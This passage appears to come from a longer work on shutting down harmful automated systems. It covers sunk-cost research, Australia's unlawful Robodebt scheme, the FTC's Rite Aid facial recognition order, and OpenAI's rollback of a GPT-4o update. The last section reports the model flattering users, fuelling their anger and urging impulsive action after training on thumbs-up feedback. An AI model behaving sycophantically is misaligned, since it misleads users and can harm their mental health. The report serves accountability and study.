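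## Australia's Robodebt and the experiments on sunk costs

The money Amsterdam had spent on Smart Check was a sunk cost, so it should not have affected the decision to stop. Many people let sunk costs influence them, and psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. Organisations also keep failing systems for other reasons, which are easy to mistake for sunk costs. Australia's Robodebt was an automated scheme that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. It ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had advised against it before it started.

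### When stopping is the better choice

An organisation should stop using a system, rather than carry on unchanged, if

*H* > *B* + *W*

*H* is the future harm that stopping can be expected to prevent. *B* is the future benefit, minus running costs, that the organisation gives up. *W* is the one-off cost of winding the system down, including any exit fee in the contract.

Suppose a benefits office has spent €6 million on fraud-screening software that wrongly flags 900 people a year. The office values the harm to each of them, from late payments, worry and appeals, at €1,800 on average. It had planned to use the software for three more years and save €3 million after running costs. Shutting it down would cost €800,000. Then:

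*H* = 3 × 900 × €1,800 = €4.86 million

*B* + *W* = €3 million + €0.8 million = €3.8 million

Stopping is better by €1.06 million. The calculation leaves out the €6 million already spent, so the answer would be the same if the office had spent €600,000 or €60 million.

The formula compares only two options, but an office usually has more. Suppose a repair costing €500,000 would prevent 80 percent of the wrong flags.

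| Option | Future benefit | Future harm | One-off cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | €3.00m | €4.86m | €0 | −€1.86m |
| Stop for good | €0 | €0 | €0.80m | −€0.80m |
| Repair and carry on | €3.00m | €0.97m | €0.50m | +€1.53m |

Here the repair is clearly best, provided it works. The office may also be unsure that the harm is real. If it puts the chance at only 70 percent, the expected harm falls to €3.4 million and carrying on is the better choice under the formula. The break-even point is about 78 percent, so a short suspension to find out could easily be worth its cost.

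An office that counts only its own budget will leave out *H*, which falls on other people, and will almost never find a reason to stop. This has the same effect as a sunk-cost error, though it is a different mistake. The formula is also irrelevant if the law forbids the system, as the Endangered Species Act forbade the Tellico Dam.

### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment on failing investments is Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Staw had 240 business students play a senior executive at an invented company. Half chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research. The others learned that a different executive had made that choice. All the students then read how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, they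 gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

| | Division had done well | Division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | 9.18 | 13.07 |
| Another executive made it | 8.35 | 9.43 |

Students gave a division the most money when it was failing and they had chosen it themselves. Researchers call this behaviour escalation of commitment. Staw argued that the students wanted to prove their first decision right. The first payment was $10 million in every case, so the experiment tested the effect of responsibility for a past decision, not the effect of the amount spent.

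Later attempts to repeat the result have been less convincing. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists one failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plan in advance, reports partial support.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested the effect of money already spent. Participants imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90 percent complete when a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 people, 41 (85 percent) would have spent the last 10 percent of the budget to finish the plane. Another group read that the company had not started such a plane and could spend its last $1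 million of research money on one. Only 10 of 60 (17 percent) would have done so.

The first group knew both that the company had spent a lot and that it had nearly finished, so either fact could explain the difference. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately and found that people were more willing to continue when the project was closer to completion, while the amount already spent had little effect.

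Arkes and Blumer's other well-known experiment used real money. They sold season tickets at a university theatre and secretly gave some randomly chosen buyers a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, while those who had received $2 or $7 off used about 3.3. In the second half of the season the groups no longer differed significantly, so any pressure people felt to get their money's worth seems to have faded within months.

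Other tests of whether people use something more when they have paid more for it have had mixed results. In a study by Klein and colleagues (2014), more than 6,000 people in 36 groups imagined having a ticket for a football match on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were slightly keener to go than those who imagined getting it free. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purifier door to door in Zambia and gave some buyers a surprise discount. The households that had paid more were no more likely to use it.

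Software projects are closer to the systems in this area of law. Keil and colleagues (2000) gave people in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore a scenario about a troubled software project that had used up 15, 40, 65 or 90 percent of its budget. In all three countries, people were more willing to continue when more of the budget had been spent. This experiment has the same weakness as the plane experiment, since a project that has spent 90 percent of its budget sounds nearly finished. In a separate survey of information systems auditors, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) estimated that 30 to 40 percent of software projects escalate to some degree. Of the explanations they tested, how close a project seemed to completion best distinguished the projects that escalated from those that did not.

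In a meta-analysis of several decades of research, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that people escalate their commitment more when they have already invested more and when they made the original decision. The sunk-cost effect is probably real, but smaller and less reliable than the plane experiment suggests. A system in daily use also has no point of completion. Its owners may keep investing because the next repair or upgrade always seems close to making it work.

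### When carrying on makes sense

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it can be rational to take past spending into account, partly because it provides information. A team that has spent two years correcting a model may have learned enough to make the next attempt more likely to succeed. It may instead have learned that the problem is too hard, so the same spending can also be a reason to stop.

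Another reason to continue is reputation, because a company known for dropping projects may find it hard to attract partners. An organisation may also have too little money left to start again, which makes the existing system more valuable to it. A nearly finished project is often worth finishing because the remaining cost is small.

These reasons all concern the future, so they fit the formula. Past work that makes a repair more likely to succeed raises the expected benefit, and any damage to the organisation's reputation from leaving raises the cost of winding down. The argument is a good reason not to call every decision to continue a sunk-cost error, but it doesn't make the money already spent a reason to continue.

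It probably explains some of the answers about the plane, because people may have assumed that a nearly finished aircraft would be worth something. It explains the theatre result less well. Discounts were given at random, so buyers could not infer anything about the plays from being charged full price, and nobody would have thought less of a buyer who stayed at home.

The reputation argument needs particular care in a public office, because an official who would look foolish for stopping a system has a personal reason to keep it running, even though this harms the people it wrongly flags.

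### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme run by Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits. The scheme used fixed rules and simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but Canada's directive would still cover a system like it.

People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software checked these reports. It took a person's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the report was right, and demanded money back if they didn't.

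This method, called income averaging, works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200 a fortnight.

| | What happened from January to June | What averaging assumed |
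|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

To avoid the debt, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old, since the scheme went back to 2010–11. Officials had used averaging before, but only rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

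### Advice before the launch

Written legal advice on the Robodebt proposal found a serious problem before launch, so it served the same purpose as an impact assessment would under a newer rule. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes what happened to that advice. The royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023.

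In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with that law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in a magazine for lawyers, dates the advice to November and reports that the inquiry found no evidence that the advice was passed on at the time. The same year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand and found that just over 95 percent differed.

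In January 2015 Social Services officials told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft brief for the minister. The brief that the minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February still mentioned legislation, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The proposal went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March with a promise of "no change to how income is assessed", and the committee approved it.

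By then, the government was counting on the savings. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post that quotes the inquiry's report, gives the expected saving as A$1.7 billion over five years. Later budgets expanded the scheme, and the total promised by 2021–22 reached A$4.77 billion.

No rule made the advice binding or required officials to show it to Cabinet. Social Services had the legal expertise, but Human Services designed the scheme and wrote the proposal.

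### Five years of warnings

The warnings continued after the launch, and the Attorney-General's Department's summary gives the response to each.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not reply, far more than the budget had assumed | A manager stopped the written briefing for the department's head |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt | The department did not appeal and did not change the scheme |
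| Mid-2017 | Consultants at PwC drafted a critical report | The department never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | A law firm gave Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Officials paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a woman challenging her debt in court had good prospects | The department took about five months to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion |
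| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General found averaging unlawful | The minister heard five weeks later, and averaging stopped in November |

The tribunal, which reviewed individual government decisions, cancelled some debts calculated from averaged income. Its rulings at this level were unpublished, so other people with debts could not use them. Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about them either. Because the department accepted each loss without appealing, it gave up only individual debts and could keep running the scheme.

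The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017, when public criticism was at its height. Social Services first withheld its 2014 advice. It then supplied the advice with a new, contrary opinion and falsely said that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman relied on the departments' assurances and reported in April that the scheme was operating lawfully. Ministers and officials then cited that report against their critics.

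The department suspended part of the scheme from February to August 2017, when it stopped applying averaged income to people who had received a first letter but had not completed a review. It then resumed the practice without settling whether averaging was legal.

By July 2017 the minister in charge, Alan Tudge, knew that the families of two people who had died by suicide had linked the deaths to the scheme. The Royal Commission criticised him for failing to order a full review. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal.

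### The court cases that ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission found that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on whether income averaging was lawful, since a court has little to decide once the disputed debt is gone. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June.

The Ombudsman's draft of a new report in March 2019 included a section on whether the scheme was legal. He removed the section after Renée Leon, head of Human Services since 2017, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". Two weeks later she received the government lawyers' advice that Masterton had a good chance of winning, but did not correct what she had told him.

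The court cases led to the request for the Solicitor-General's opinion, and in October lawyers advised that the government had no arguable defence against Amato. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Eight days later the court declared, with the government's agreement, that Amato's debt was invalid. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

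### Repayments and compensation

In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on income averaging and began refunding what people had paid. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

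Lawyers successfully appealed against that settlement, which predated the evidence given to the Royal Commission. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026. This includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. In September parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* to exempt the payments from certain rules. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the plan was to keep the payments tax-free and stop them from reducing anyone's benefits.

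The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme saved A$406 million, less than 9 percent of the savings promised in successive budgets, and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back. The net loss was A$565 million. SBS News puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful claims and the two settlements.

### What kept the scheme going

Robodebt looks like a typical case of escalation. When the online system failed, the department hired consultants and large numbers of temporary staff to keep the scheme running. But the summary by the Attorney-General's Department contains almost nothing about officials wanting to justify money already spent. People rarely write down that motive, so it may have mattered more than the documents suggest.

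There is far more evidence about the promised savings. The Royal Commission found that staff were under such pressure to deliver them that "it was never an option to stop". The savings were expected future benefits, not sunk costs, so officials were right in principle to consider them. Their mistake was to keep using a figure that was no longer believable and to count money they could not legally collect. Using the promised savings as *B* in the formula at the start of this section would have given the wrong answer even without a sunk-cost error.

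Tudge also believed that the Cabinet decision bound him. He made the system easier to use, and the Royal Commission concluded that he did so partly to save face after praising it in public. This motive is closer to what Staw described, since Tudge had a public position to defend.

Concern for their careers also discouraged officials from disclosing the problem. The Royal Commission inferred that Human Services' chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, avoided giving frank advice in 2018 partly because it would have raised the question of why she had not given it in 2017. It also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department until September 2017, had stopped the PwC report because its contents would damage the department's reputation and her own. Each concealment made the next more likely, because anyone who disclosed the problem would have had to explain the earlier silence.

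The National Anti-Corruption Commission took a more limited view in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services in 2015 about the use of averaging, and that Serena Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and one other official of corrupt conduct, which does not settle whether they managed the scheme badly. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak.

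The investigators also disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought a minister with 51 proposals in one budget submission could rely on his department's assurance.

The Royal Commission also accepted that several officials honestly believed averaging was legal because the department had long used it as a last resort. This explains some of the persistence without a hidden motive. The commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable and to "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch that designed the scheme.

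McAfee, Mialon and Mialon's reasons for continuing do little to justify the government's decision to keep Robodebt running. The scheme was never close to completion, and its running costs grew. What officials learned from operating it, from the pilot onwards, was mostly evidence against it. Its defenders protected their reputations for a while, but doing so led to a much larger scandal.

### Setting limits in advance

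Deciding beforehand what result would end a project can reduce escalation. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several techniques in an experiment about investing in a struggling product. Two of the most effective were setting a minimum target, with a change of policy if the product missed it, and judging managers on how carefully they decided instead of how the decision turned out.

A limit can also make people stop too soon. Heath (1995) found that people who set a budget often refuse to exceed it, even when spending a little more would pay off. This is a reason to base the limit on harm or errors, which are some evidence of what will happen next, rather than on money spent.

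Human Services had figures it could have used as limits. Before the 2015 pilot, for example, it could have decided not to go ahead if more than 20 percent of people failed to reply, since averaging was most dangerous for those who sent no evidence. The actual figure was 60 percent. But the department would have applied the limit itself, and somebody there stopped the briefing on the results.

### Letting somebody else decide

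If people escalate to defend their own decisions, a newcomer should find it easier to stop. The students in Staw's experiment did give less money to a failing division when somebody else had chosen it. Most of the earlier evidence came from students, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*. They found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones, but no support for the other measure they tested, reducing the risk that a project would fail.

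The benefit may not last. According to FORRT, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) found no evidence in the first of two experiments that it persisted over time. A newcomer can also take on a predecessor's commitment. In *Vicarious entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) found that people who felt a connection with the original decision-maker were more likely to keep investing in that person's failing choice.

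Banks provide evidence from real decisions. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that moved borrowers to a different decision-maker once a loan officer rated the borrowers as risky. The new decision-makers escalated their commitment less, but some officers avoided giving the rating to keep the borrower. Agencies that assess their own AI systems can have a similar incentive.

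A new decision-maker needs information from people who have nothing to lose by giving it. Robodebt's change of leadership achieved little. Leon had not designed the scheme, and in 2018 she repeatedly asked Musolino whether it was lawful. Musolino, who had worked on it for years, assured her that it was. Campbell, meanwhile, moved to the top job at Social Services, the department that was supposed to know the law.

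### Outside review

Most of Robodebt's many outside reviewers either lacked the power to stop it or were unwilling to use the powers they had. The tribunal could cancel only the debt it was reviewing. PwC worked for the department. The privacy regulator carried out three narrow assessments of how the scheme handled data, and because it chose assessments instead of a formal investigation, it could not demand documents.

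The Ombudsman had stronger powers but relied on cooperation. The Royal Commission thought he should have compelled answers once it was clear the departments' evidence was incomplete. Unlike the Ombudsman, the Federal Court could make a binding ruling, and the government could not negotiate over the wording. But the court became involved only because Masterton and Amato sued, almost four years after the scheme began.

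The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question, so that a department can't leave out an awkward opinion. It also recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was told in February 2026 that the government had made these changes. It believes that with competent independent advice, Cabinet would very probably not have approved the scheme without new legislation, and might not have approved it at all.

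But attaching advice to a budget proposal helps only before a system is approved. For systems already running, the Royal Commission suggested that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and technical workings. The recommendation does not mention a power to switch systems off. Without that power, the body could tell a department that its software was creating false debts, as the tribunal did in 2017, and the department could keep using it.

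## Rite Aid: a regulator's order that ties testing to shutdown

Unlike the auditing body suggested for Australia, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was able to make test results binding, though only for one company. It accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition for years without checking how often it was wrong. In a settlement, Rite Aid agreed to give up the technology for five years. It also agreed to stop using any later biometric surveillance system, one that analyses faces, voices or other bodily traits, if it could not remove the risks.

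### False matches in the stores

The FTC says Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to its complaint (FTC, 2023), employees added photos of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest" to a database, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the photos were blurry or badly lit. The system compared each customer's face with the database and, if the similarity score was high enough, sent an alert to employees' phones, usually without the score. For most people in the database, employees were instructed to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

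Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. One photo from a store in the Bronx, New York, set off more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Another photo set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores.

The size of the database helps explain this. Suppose the software wrongly matches only one pair of faces in 10 million. If a store has 500 customers a day and compares each of them with 20,000 photos, it makes 10 million comparisons and can expect one false alert a day. With a local list of 200 photos, it could expect one every 100 days. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the buyer tests the system under the conditions in its stores.

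The system affected some groups of customers more than others. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Those figures imply that a store in those other areas was about six times as likely to have it. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, and alerts were more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, or when they were for people with typically female names. In one store, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a photo they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

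The complaint contains no error rates by race or sex, because Rite Aid never measured them. The company didn't ask its first vendor for test results, and the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot but didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. It then switched to a second vendor, again without seeking evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation recommended expanding the program after the pilot and listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid hardly looked for warnings, unlike Robodebt's officials, who had ignored or hidden the ones they received.

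Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied these allegations in the settlement. According to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*, the company said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, when a pilot ended.

### What the order required

A federal judge approved the settlement in February 2024, and the FTC's *Decision* of 5 March 2024 put its terms into force. The table lists the main duties in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

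| Part of the order | What Rite Aid had to do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use no facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or online shops | Five years |
| Deletion | Destroy the customer images and anything derived from them | Within 45 days |
| Assessment | Study in writing the risks of any other biometric surveillance system | Before use, then yearly |
| Testing | Measure error rates, including differences by race, sex, age and disability | Before use, then yearly |
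| Oversight | Give the assessment to the board of directors | Yearly |
| Complaints | Confirm receipt, then investigate and reply | 7 days, then 30 more |
| Stop | End or refuse deployment if either trigger applies | As soon as it applies |

The ban had little immediate effect because Rite Aid had already stopped using facial recognition. The other duties mattered more for the future, because the order as a whole was to last at least 20 years. Rite Aid could have brought back facial recognition in 2029, but only under the monitoring program. The program would have applied immediately to a system that recognised people by their voice or walk.

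The assessment had to cover, among other things, what employees would do after a false match, what data the developer had used to train the software, and which neighbourhoods the system would operate in. The tests had to imitate real conditions in the stores and use volunteers. Rite Aid also had to require its vendors by contract to supply the information it needed for the assessment. This would have ruled out vendors that refused to explain their products.

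The order required the company to stop using the system if there was no "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that its outputs were likely to be accurate. The company also had to stop if there was reason to believe that false outputs could cause customers substantial harm or discrimination, and changes to the program had not "substantially and timely eliminated" the risk.

A general duty to mitigate is weaker than the Rite Aid order, because a company can usually meet it by making a reasonable effort. Suppose a yearly test shows that a system wrongly flags 20 in every 10,000 Black customers and 5 in every 10,000 white ones. The company retrains its guards and raises the score needed for an alert, and the rate for Black customers falls to 15. The company has mitigated the risk, but Black customers are still three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Under the order, it would struggle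 to argue that it had substantially eliminated the risk, so it would have to stop using the system.

The evidence requirement is stricter still, because the company must prove that the system works. Canada's questionnaire scores unknown risks as low, but Rite Aid could not have used a system at all without evidence of its accuracy. The order also allowed time for repairs, which avoided some of the problems with New York's repealed clause. The same conditions applied to deploying a system as to keeping one, so they also set a standard for switching it back on.

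Some of the wording is still vague. The order doesn't define "timely", and "likely to be accurate" could mean that 51 percent of alerts are right or that 99 percent are. Both triggers cover only wrong outputs. A system that correctly recognised everyone who had ever shoplifted, and was used to keep them out of the only pharmacy in town, would not have met either trigger.

Rite Aid would also have done the testing itself and decided whether a trigger applied. The order required an FTC-approved independent assessor only for the company's data security. The FTC could demand the biometric assessments and test results, and a company that breaks an FTC order risks civil penalties. But the FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order on data security, partly by failing to keep proper records.

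### Deleting the model as well as the data

Rite Aid had to destroy the customer photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older practice of making wrongdoers give up their profits. The company also had to tell outside firms that had received the images to delete them and anything built from them. It did not have to tell government bodies to do the same, so any police force that had received a photo could keep it.

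The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, according to the law paper *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. The case was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data and had already gone out of business. In 2021 the FTC applied the remedy to Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos and videos, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

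WW, formerly Weight Watchers, followed in 2022. Its Kurbo app offered weight-loss help to children, and the government accused the company of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

In all these cases, the main complaint was about how the company had obtained or kept the data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy has since expanded. Rite Aid is an example, since the FTC objected mainly to what the company did with its photos.

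Deleting a model does more than switching it off, because a company can restart a dormant model, sell it, or use it to train a successor. The risk is greatest in a bankruptcy, when creditors want to sell whatever has value. Deleting the training data alone would not prevent this, because the model keeps what it has learned.

It is also hard to remove a photo's influence from a trained model precisely. Training on a photo slightly changes many of the numbers that make up the model, and later photos change the same numbers again, so there is no separate part to remove. The reliable method is to discard the model and train a new one without the unlawful data. Engineers have developed methods that need less computing, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed every trace of the data.

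A developer can prepare by dividing its training data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate small model on each. It then has to retrain only the models whose parts contain unlawful photos, which could be one model or all 20. Read literally, the phrase "in whole or in part" applies however small the unlawful share is, so a model trained on 10 million photos would have to be deleted even if only 1,000 of them were unlawful.

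Other companies may also have copies of the model, either because they licensed it or because they built their own versions. The regulator usually has to rely on a sworn statement that the original has been deleted.

Deletion can come long after a company obtains the data. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 12 years later, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them, but didn't say how long it had used those models. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from the photos still exist.

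### The position in 2026

Nobody will find out how well the stop clause works at Rite Aid. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, filed again in May 2025, and closed its last stores that October. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, still describes the ban as in force. The order binds the company's successors, but a rival that bought only some leases or prescription files probably doesn't count as one.

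The FTC has cancelled another AI order from the same period. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering such a service for 20 years, reasoning that users would probably post fake reviews. Under Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency had to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr's order was the first it cancelled, on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

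The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons. The original complaint mentioned users who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but did not allege that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any deception. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

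This reasoning would not justify cancelling the Rite Aid order, because that complaint described real customers whom employees had searched, accused or thrown out. But the reversal shows that a ban obtained by settlement can be cancelled when the agency's leadership changes. Rytr consented to the reversal, as most companies in its position would, and both remaining commissioners voted for it. By one lawyer's count in Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. A court can sometimes block a cancellation. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in September to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between the FTC and TikTok.

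The FTC still claims the power to order deletion, but it has become less keen to use it. In July 2023 an FTC official called the remedy a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regarded such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, point out that neither the OkCupid settlement, published the same day, nor an earlier $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required any deletion. Clarifai deleted its models without being ordered to, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing.

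### One company at a time

The best argument for compelled deletion is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. If the worst outcome is an order to delete the raw data, a company can collect data unlawfully, train a model on it and keep the model, which is the valuable part. Kate Kaye, a journalist quoted in Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms*, says these models are core to how many companies make money. The argument is especially strong for the FTC, which generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. OkCupid's settlement did not require deletion, so the company had to do little more than promise not to mislead users again.

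The argument for deleting a model is weaker if only a small part of its data was unlawful. Deleting the whole model then also destroys lawful work and may harm customers who rely on the model. A large company can afford to retrain, but a small one may have to close. Deletion can also destroy evidence that wrongly accused customers need in court. The Rite Aid order partly addressed this by exempting anything the law required the company to keep.

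A more basic objection is that these orders reach only companies the regulator has already caught. The FTC filed its case more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the software, too late to protect anyone in its stores. *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, by the privacy group EPIC, calls the company "not much of an outlier", yet no other retailer has to meet the order's testing requirements. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whether using untested facial recognition on customers is an unfair practice, so the case set no precedent. European regulators, by contrast, will be able to order recalls under a general law, without the company's agreement.

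Orders can still influence companies they don't bind. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, called the Rite Aid terms a "strong baseline" for an algorithmic fairness program. Baker Botts' *FTC Order Settling AI Bias Claim Outlines Some Baseline Best Practices* advised other companies to consider the terms when writing their own policies. A company that follows this advice can copy the yearly tests and leave out the duty to stop. Meador has said that the FTC does not want to regulate privacy in advance through its settlements and will instead issue guidance, which companies would be free to ignore.

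## GPT-4o and later general-purpose models: rolling back, retiring and holding back

AI companies sometimes withdraw their own products or updates without an order from a regulator. OpenAI has done so several times with GPT-4o, which it added to ChatGPT in May 2024. In April 2025 it began reversing an update to the model four days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users. That August it removed the model, then brought it back when users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

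### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. The model also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI considered a possible risk to mental health.

The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward agreement. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

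| Check before launch | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | No obstacle; they mostly covered misuse by malicious people |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems |

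OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because its figures were good, even though some testers were uneasy about it. A week later, the company described that decision as "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update's flattery broke the company's own Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had this standard but no test of whether the update met it, so a rule that automatically stopped any model that failed a test would not have helped.

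The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback was easy for several reasons. OpenAI still had the old version, and users had been content with it the week before. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could switch without anyone else's cooperation. Nobody had had time to build anything around the new version, and OpenAI lost only one update out of several.

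OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It had previously used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block launches. The promise is binding but self-imposed. It sets no threshold, and OpenAI decides whether testers' doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

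### The model people did not want to lose

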